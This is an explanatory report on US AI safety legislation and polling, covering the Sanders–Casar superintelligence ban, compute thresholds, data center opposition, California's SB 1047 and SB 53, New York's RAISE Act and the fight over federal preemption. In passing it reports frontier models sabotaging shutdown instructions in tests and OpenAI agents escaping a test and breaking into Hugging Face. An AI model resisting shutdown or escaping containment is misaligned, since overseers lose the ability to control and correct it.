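On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The summary that his office published, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives these terms:

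- Nobody could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
- Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.
- The agency, at cabinet level, would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", an expression that usually means dissolving it.
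- The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

The definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is AI far beyond the best humans. It is unclear from the summary whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. If it is with an average person, some models already on sale might qualify.

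The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists systems with abilities such as subverting shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. In the summary, the agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. Frontier models have already sabotaged shutdown instructions in tests, so the announcement's version would make those models illegal rather than require their developers to fix them.

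No single poll result covers the whole bill. Verasight asked about a pause that, like the bill's, would last until rules were in place, and 67% favored it. A permanent ban is much less popular. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 30% thought that superhuman AI, meaning AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, should never be developed. The Future of Life Institute found that 17% thought the same of expert-level AI, which performs about as well as skilled people, and another 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe and controllable. The bill's definition includes systems that only match humans, so the 17% figure may better indicate support for its permanent ban.

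The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and an AI agency would also have to write rules before the pause could end. A president could shorten the pause by having the agency publish weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Supporters of a pause can cite AI companies' own statements. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar statement about slowing down in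 February. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and a law would remove that problem among American companies.

The main argument against the bill is that it would not remove competition between countries. President Trump opposes slowing down because he expects China to gain an advantage. The bill calls for seeking agreements abroad, but the American pause would begin before any such agreement existed. None of the questions that found majority support for a pause or ban mentioned that China might continue. When AIPI mentioned that possibility in its question on shared international standards, support was 55%.

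The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Much milder proposals failed to reach a vote in 2026, and this one would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The day Sanders and Casar announced it, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump on AI, but that does not mean a pause is close to having a majority in Congress.

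### Compute thresholds and caps

A ban on superintelligence has a practical difficulty, which is that a developer may find out what a system can do only after building it. Compute is easier to measure in advance. Training a model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^25 operations. A model twice that size, trained on the same text, would need about 1.2 × 10^26.

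A compute threshold applies a law only to developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, developers of models above it might have to publish test results or report incidents, but they could still build the models. A compute cap at the same level would make those models illegal. Legislators like thresholds because they exempt small developers, who can't afford that much compute, and because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply.

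California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same abilities from less compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a model that takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, its developer could train an equally capable one with about 6 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold.

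A threshold could therefore miss some of the models that legislators most wanted to cover. Fine-tuning and other modifications might push a few of them over the threshold, since California counts that compute too. A company with one model above the threshold can also have company-wide duties, but a model below it is exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model, however capable it is. Enforcement could also be difficult, because outsiders can only estimate a model's training compute unless the developer discloses it.

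A lower threshold would cover these models again, along with weaker ones from smaller companies. Congress could also set the threshold in dollars, as the AI Kill Switch Act does at $100 million of compute, but then the amount of compute allowed would change with prices. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the rent falls to $1, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26, and a developer could use twice as much compute to train a model before reaching the threshold. Tests of what a model can do would be a more direct criterion, but a company would have to build the model before it knew which rules applied.

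Better algorithms are an even bigger problem for a cap, because they would let companies keep building more capable models under a fixed limit of 10^26 operations. The cap would therefore not achieve the ban that 63% of AIPI's respondents chose over no regulation. The government would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Limits would still slow companies down, since researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run.

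There is little evidence of what the public thinks about limits on computing power. None of the 35 questions in AIPI's June survey is about a compute threshold or cap. The closest is about export controls that would restrict sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. These had 64% support and 16% opposition, with more support among Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%). But export controls limit other countries' computing power, and people who support them might not accept a limit at home. Few voters are likely to have a view on whether 10^26 is the right threshold, so a pollster would have to explain the idea first, and the explanation would affect the answers.

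### Data centers

Voters have much stronger opinions about data centers. Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026, and several pollsters tracked it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) and its summer follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), report two surveys of largely the same people. Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026) compares two polls by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The Quinnipiac figure for March comes from Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026).

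| Pollster | When | Opposed to a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | December 2025 | 32% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 65% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Navigator | September 2026 | 58% |

Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's results on local data centers were 16 points apart in the same month, a gap as large as some of the changes over time. One reason is that Annenberg lets people answer "neither", which 30% did. Another 49% opposed a local data center and 21% supported one, so opponents made up 70% of those who took a side. The trend within each pollster's results is more reliable. When Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 people, opposition had risen by about 12 points in four months and support had fallen from 21% to 14%.

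In October, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

When pollsters ask for reasons, most people name local effects. Among opponents in the March Quinnipiac poll, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. In Navigator's September poll, 44% of adults picked energy use and higher utility bills as a main concern, 38% picked scarce water, 29% picked less reliable electricity, and 24% picked secretive approvals that give residents too little say. A separate AP-NORC poll found that concern about AI's environmental impact in general also grew over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*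 (2026).

Annenberg's figures support the view that much of the opposition to data centers has little to do with controlling AI. That opposition jumped, but the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68%, and the share expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than non-users to expect such harm (29% versus 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%).

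AIPI's pairings, however, suggest that voters care about more than local costs. Support for a local ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included rules for the AI systems inside the data center, so at least a third of the ban's supporters did not choose it over those rules. The rules wouldn't lower electricity bills or save water, so they should have made no difference to voters who cared only about local costs.

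Part of the reason may be that the option without rules sounded unattractive because it left responsibility for illegal activity with users. The option with rules also promised help for displaced workers, so some of the movement could reflect worries about jobs. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, since a voter can object to a data center's electricity use and also be more willing to accept it if the AI inside is under some control. The 38% who wanted a ban regardless may include most of the people with firm local objections. AIPI did not offer the option of a data center that paid for its own power, which could have tested this. Democrats split evenly between the ban and data centers with AI rules, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred the rules by 54% to 29%.

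### Moratoriums on construction

Governments have adopted pauses only for data centers. Since August 2025, towns and counties in several states, including Missouri, Indiana, Georgia and North Carolina, have temporarily banned building them. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* cites a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, which found that at least 11 states were considering similar policies by the spring of 2026.

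Local bans on data centers succeeded where proposals for an AI pause did not, partly because local governments already control land use. A county board can refuse a building permit without settling what superintelligence means or how to deal with China. Its members also answer to the residents who would live beside the data center. But a local ban does little to increase human control of AI, because the company can build in another county and the ban doesn't affect how it uses the computers it already has.

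A national moratorium would have more effect. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed one in 2026, before the superintelligence bill. It would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, which would make it harder for companies to move their computers abroad.

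The bill turns a popular local grievance into pressure for federal AI rules. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published the text, which opens with warnings from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman about the dangers of AI or the need to slow it down. The bill would in effect limit the country's total supply of computing power, but it would not cap how much one model may use. A company could still put more of its existing chips into a single training run, or improve its algorithms to build more capable models with the same chips.

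## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

No federal bill on frontier models has come to a final vote, so nobody can compare the polls on those bills with an outcome. That comparison is possible in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful models, in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Between May and September of that year, the bill's supporters and opponents polled Californians about it, first separately and then together, and found support ranging from 28% to 77%.

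### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The American Prospect reported in August 2024 that no known model had an estimated training cost above $100 million, so the bill mainly concerned models that nobody had built yet.

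The developer of a covered model would have had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure, and publish a redacted copy.
- Also before training, it had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
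- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.
- It could not punish employees or contractors who reported dangers or violations.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

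Under SB 1047, a full shutdown meant halting the model's training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer decided when to shut a model down, though it had to describe in its protocol when it would do so. No official could directly order a shutdown, whereas the Department of Homeland Security could under the AI Kill Switch Act. The attorney general would have had to ask a court to order one.

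The bill would also have let the attorney general sue for damages and penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Even if its model contributed to a disaster, a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its duties, most of which required "reasonable care".

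### The rival polls

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll, a survey of 800 likely voters in May. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77% of them supported the bill. A July poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found 59% support and 20% opposition, and Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) includes the poll's full wording.

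In August the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports 28% support and 46% opposition among 1,005 likely voters. Critics of the bill had complained about the earlier polls, so AIPI wrote its next questions with one of them, Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support and 25% opposition in their September poll of 1,018 likely voters.

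| Poll | What respondents read about the bill | Case for | Case against | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" | Tests could reveal dangers to the power grid or financial system, or help with biological weapons | None | 77% | Not published |
| AIPI, July | Companies must run safety tests, and are liable for catastrophes if they took no precautions | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Lost innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small developers | 59% | 20% |
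| Chamber of Commerce, August | A new state agency decides how companies may develop models, and start-ups may face large fines | None | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board, lawsuits by the attorney general | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power in the industry, harm to open-source AI | 62% | 25% |

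AIPI ran two more polls in August. Early in the month 65% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, according to AIPI's *Poll*, and by the end of the month support was 70%, as The American Prospect reported. Opinion was probably stable, with respondents becoming more willing to give one. Between July and early August, support rose from 59% to 65% and opposition rose from 20% to 25%, while the share who were not sure fell from 22% to about 10%. Among people who took a side, support was 75% in July, 72% in early August and 71% in the September poll with Ball.

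On the same basis, support in the Chamber's poll was 38%. The Chamber surveyed people a week after AIPI's first August poll, so a change in opinion can't explain the difference.

### Which phrases made the difference

The Chamber's question described fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" that ignored "orders from state bureaucrats". It did not mention safety, the tests the bill required, or the kinds of disaster the bill was meant to prevent. Just before this question, respondents had read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs in five years, and had rated how important it was for the state to lead the industry.

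No pollster varied these phrases one at a time, so their separate effects can't be measured. But AIPI's July poll rules out some explanations. Its respondents also read that the bill might push companies out of the state and would hit small developers hardest, and they still supported it by almost three to one. A new agency wasn't enough to make the bill unpopular either. When AIPI asked about eight elements of the bill separately, a new division to oversee compliance was the least popular, but 53% supported it and 13% opposed it. The remaining explanations are the mentions of fines and bureaucrats and the failure to state the bill's purpose. The missing purpose probably mattered most, because respondents who read only about a bill's drawbacks have no reason to accept them.

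The Chamber told The American Prospect that its question drew on the bill's own language about penalties. The bill could have led to fines of tens of millions of dollars, but its developer duties applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning one that was already covered, and few people would call a company with that budget a small start-up.

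The supporters' wording also had faults. David Binder Research's question included no opposing argument and used the phrase "reasonable safeguards", which is hard to object to. AIPI's July question included three of the opponents' complaints about the economy, but also described them as accusing supporters of "fear mongering", which may have made them less persuasive. In a separate AIPI question, 70% said the bill should hold developers liable for catastrophes that their models cause. That question described a harsher rule than the bill contained, because it left out the condition that the developer must have failed in its duties.

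Wording similarly affected answers about who should act. When the Chamber asked whether the federal or state level was better for AI safety policy, 51% chose federal and 25% chose state. When AIPI and Ball asked whether California should lead if Congress remained inactive, 47% said it should and 34% wanted only federal rules. Many Californians seem to have preferred a national law but accepted a state one as a substitute.

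### What the joint poll settled

In the poll with Ball, respondents read about the audits, the new board and the attorney general's power to sue, along with the opponents' argument in wording a sceptic had approved. A majority of every party group supported SB 1047, including 53% of Republicans. This contradicts the claim that Californians opposed the bill when they knew what was in it.

It is weaker evidence of how firm that support was. Later questions in the same poll added further objections and then the names of prominent people on each side.

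| Question | For the bill | Against | For, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose, after a short description | 62% | 25% | 71% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after more arguments | 54% | 28% | 66% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after names | 48% | 33% | 59% |

Part of this decline comes from the change of question, since a person can support a bill without agreeing with its advocates. But naming supporters and opponents also seems to have had an effect. The supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Between the second question and the third, support for the bill's side fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats and was almost unchanged among Republicans. Democrats who knew little about AI may have adopted Pelosi's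 position.

Ball's involvement also doesn't show that the sample, which AIPI drew from online panels, was reliable, or that people had thought about the bill before the survey. AIPI's July results suggest that many had not. While 59% supported the bill, only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it, and the share who were not sure was 22% on the first question and 38% on the second. People may have liked the idea but felt unqualified to tell a legislator how to vote.

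### Gun background checks on the ballot

Two votes in 2016 suggest that a campaign can remove much of this kind of support. Nevada and Maine voted on whether to require background checks for most gun sales between private individuals, which 85% to 90% of Americans favoured in national polls. Nevada's measure passed with just over 50% of the vote, a margin of about 10,000 votes out of 1.1 million, and Maine's failed with 48%.

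Money alone doesn't explain this, since supporters outspent opponents in both states. Opponents focused on the details of the measures, warning for example that a hunter who lent a rifle to a friend might need to go through a dealer. A voter could want background checks and still reject that rule. Nevada's measure also relied on the FBI to run the checks, a flaw that no opinion poll would have found. The FBI declined, and the law went unenforced until the legislature replaced it in 2019.

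Opponents of SB 1047 could have used the same approach, talking about open-source software or fines for start-ups without arguing against safety. The May survey, in which respondents heard no objections, is the most comparable to the background-check polls. If its 77% support had dropped by as much as support for background checks did, the bill would have ended up at around 40%. The 62% in the joint poll should have held up better, because those respondents had already heard some of the case against the bill.

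The drop might well be smaller, because millions of people own guns and had a personal stake in the 2016 measures, while hardly any Californians train frontier models. To win, the industry would have had to convince everyone else that the bill threatened their jobs. The Chamber's poll shows how well that message works when people hear nothing else, but in a real campaign voters would also have heard about bioweapons.

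The gun votes don't explain what happened to SB 1047, because its opponents had to persuade only the governor, not the public. Newsom was in his second and final term, so California's voters could not remove him at the next election. Legislators also faced little electoral risk. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said that a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a supporter and 16% less likely.

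### Passage and veto

The legislature passed the bill easily. An early version had passed the Senate by 32 to one, and the first count in the Assembly, on 28 August, was 41 to nine. By then Wiener had made concessions, many of them to meet objections from Anthropic, which wrote that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI and Google opposed the bill.

Opponents then focused on the governor. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. According to The American Prospect, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist who was a friend of Newsom's, and the start-up investor Y Combinator hired another with close ties to him. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto, and Pelosi came out against the bill the next day. Three of the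 eight, who represented parts of Silicon Valley, had received a large share of their biggest donations from technology companies, their employees and investors. The donations do not prove a motive, since representatives of Silicon Valley would hear the industry's arguments anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the supporters' side, suggests that Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most influential.

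Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act without Congress. He gave three main objections:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
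- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first objection is reasonable, since training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But it supports a broader law, or one that tests abilities directly, and Newsom later signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would also have partly addressed the problem by having a state agency update the threshold every year from 2027. The second objection applies better to rules about biased hiring software than to rules about bioweapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its owner sells it as a writing assistant. Newsom could act on the third objection, and he asked a group of experts to do the analysis.

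### The expert report and SB 53

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency about risks and safeguards, a system for reporting incidents, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. It partly agreed with Newsom on thresholds, advising that no single measure would be enough and that policymakers should be able to change both the numbers and the measures.

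Wiener turned the recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its requirements to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which SB 1047 did not require.

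SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and a court could have found that a company's protocol fell short of that standard. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and lets the state penalise it for failing to do so, but doesn't prescribe how strict the framework must be. Under SB 53, a cautious company that commits to a lot could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one that commits to little, although a thin framework would be public and might embarrass the company that wrote it.

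Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the last days of the session, lists the changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, and the Department of Technology now only advises the legislature on that question. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups still opposed it or wanted further changes. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to eight, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

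Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of an incident that companies must report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI may well have had no duty to report the incident. SB 1047 would have counted a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If the models were above that bill's thresholds, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the attorney general within three days.

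### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a bill closer to SB 1047 in June 2025. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the output of a larger one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the bill banned frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

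That month, Shelter (2025) reported in *NEW POLL* that 84% of New Yorkers supported the act and 8% opposed it. Shelter's firm ran the poll, and he used it to urge Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act, which he described as requiring tests for catastrophic risks before release. Support was similar in Massachusetts, where 75% of voters supported a package of AI safety rules before the state legislature and 13% opposed it, according to MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*.

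Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of California's law, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul's explanation was that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

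Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They remove the ban on releasing dangerous models. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law still differs from California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which large developers must register with and pay for. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, though both states define an incident equally narrowly. The department can also write further rules, so New York's law could become stricter without another vote.

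| Duty or power in SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol | Kept, for large developers | Kept, for large developers |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Dropped | Dropped |
| Assess each model for critical harm before release | Weakened: the company follows its own framework and publishes a summary | Weakened in the same way |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Dropped | Dropped |
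| Yearly independent audit | Dropped | Dropped |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days, fewer kinds of incident | Partly kept: 72 hours, fewer kinds of incident |
| Protect whistleblowers, including contractors | Weakened: only employees who work on these risks | Not included |
| Penalties of up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
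| A state board with a say over which models the law covers | Dropped: a department gives advice | Replaced by an office with rule-making power |
| Cloud companies check customers who could train a covered model | Dropped | Dropped |

### Dilution or improvement

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and the table supports that description. California's maximum penalty equals about ten minutes of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. Large majorities of the public had supported several SB 1047 duties that SB 53 left out. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 73% wanted models to have an emergency shutdown and 6% did not, while 67% wanted companies to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm. In early August, 69% wanted whistleblower rules that covered contractors, and 17% preferred narrower ones.

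The other view is that SB 1047 had flaws and the later laws fixed them. The best example is how it treated modified models. A developer that published a model's weights would have had to take reasonable care that other people's versions did not cause critical harm, unless those people had done enough fine-tuning to count as developers themselves. It is very hard to foresee what thousands of strangers will do with a model, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing weights. The bill also left "mass casualties" undefined, while SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even Ball, in a Lawfare podcast after the veto, called transparency about safety plans "a good idea in general for the industry", and both states kept that part of SB 1047.

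This defence works for only some of the changes. The ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk depended on a vague standard, and lawmakers had grounds to replace it with something clearer. The weaker whistleblower protection and the end to audits are better described as dilution. Newsom's message called for neither, and his own experts had recommended outside evaluation. The committee's analysis attributes both cuts to the bill's opponents.

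Neither state kept the shutdown clause, although Newsom did not criticise it in 2024 and was promoting a stronger version two years later. Its loss may have made little practical difference so far. The clause would have applied only to copies that a developer controls, and Anthropic was able to suspend two models for everyone in June 2026 without such a law. It would have mattered more for a company that had not prepared for an emergency, and for holding that company to account afterwards.

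The polls can't show whether voters would have accepted their legislators' compromise. In AIPI's early August 2024 poll, 55% of Californians wanted SB 1047 left as it was and 23% wanted it less strict, but AIPI did not tell them that the governor might veto the strict version. After Newsom's veto, Wiener's realistic choice in 2025 was between a law that Newsom would sign and no law. Most voters would probably also have chosen the law, since very few in AIPI's 2026 poll preferred no regulation to mandatory standards.

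## The fight over overriding state AI laws

By June 2026 California, New York and Illinois had safety laws for frontier models, while Congress had passed none. Congress can preempt such laws, which means passing a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. States can't enforce preempted rules because the Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law.

A federal AI law can set minimum requirements that states may exceed, or it can stop states from requiring more than it does. Congress can also bar states from regulating AI and pass no rules of its own, which would leave frontier developers with no safety statute to obey. Republicans tried this in 2025, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to one. Most voters who had an opinion also opposed it, so public opinion may have helped to block it.

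### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House narrowly passed President Trump's budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls it unprecedented to preempt state laws without a federal replacement.

A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore turned the ban into a funding condition, so that states that regulated AI would lose federal broadband money. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes a condition on $500 million of new funds. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the revised text held the whole $42 billion programme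 hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

In the last weekend of June, Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children and a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. But the exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organisations warned that this clause could still defeat child-safety laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the letter seems to have changed Blackburn's mind. When Cruz wouldn't remove the clause, she joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted to delete it shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis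 voting against.

### Early polls on the moratorium

A week after the House vote, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published a survey of 1,022 voters by the polling firm Echelon Insights (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 2025). In the survey, 59% opposed putting a ten-year preemption of state AI rules into the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

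The same release also reports 81% agreement with a statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That wording is leading, and the statement contains no argument for the ban, so the 59% is the better measure. Common Sense Media was also a party to the dispute, because it had led a coalition of 77 organisations against the provision that month.

In June the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that also opposed preemption, surveyed 763 people who voted in 2024. In its report, *Americans oppose the AI regulation moratorium by a 3 to 1 margin*, 55% opposed the moratorium, 18% favoured it and 27% were unsure. The institute also says Americans didn't know about the provision when the House passed it. Many respondents were therefore probably hearing of it for the first time.

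### Whether public opinion defeated it

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the vote showed how unpopular unregulated AI is among voters and legislators in both parties (Gross, 2025, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*). The polls are consistent with this, but the order of events suggests that other pressures influenced the vote more.

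The vote margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to delete it only after his deal with Blackburn had collapsed. In *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Brown and O'Brien (2025) quote him as saying that the deal could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. Voters' opinions can't have changed much in the last hours before the vote, yet Brown and O'Brien also report that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said it had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier.

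Cruz may have overestimated his chances. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so opponents needed four Republican votes to delete the provision if every Democrat joined them. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Susan Collins sponsored the deletion along with Blackburn, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Those four could have removed the provision without Blackburn if none of them had accepted a compromise. A handful of Republicans decided the outcome, and their reasons matter more than average national opinion.

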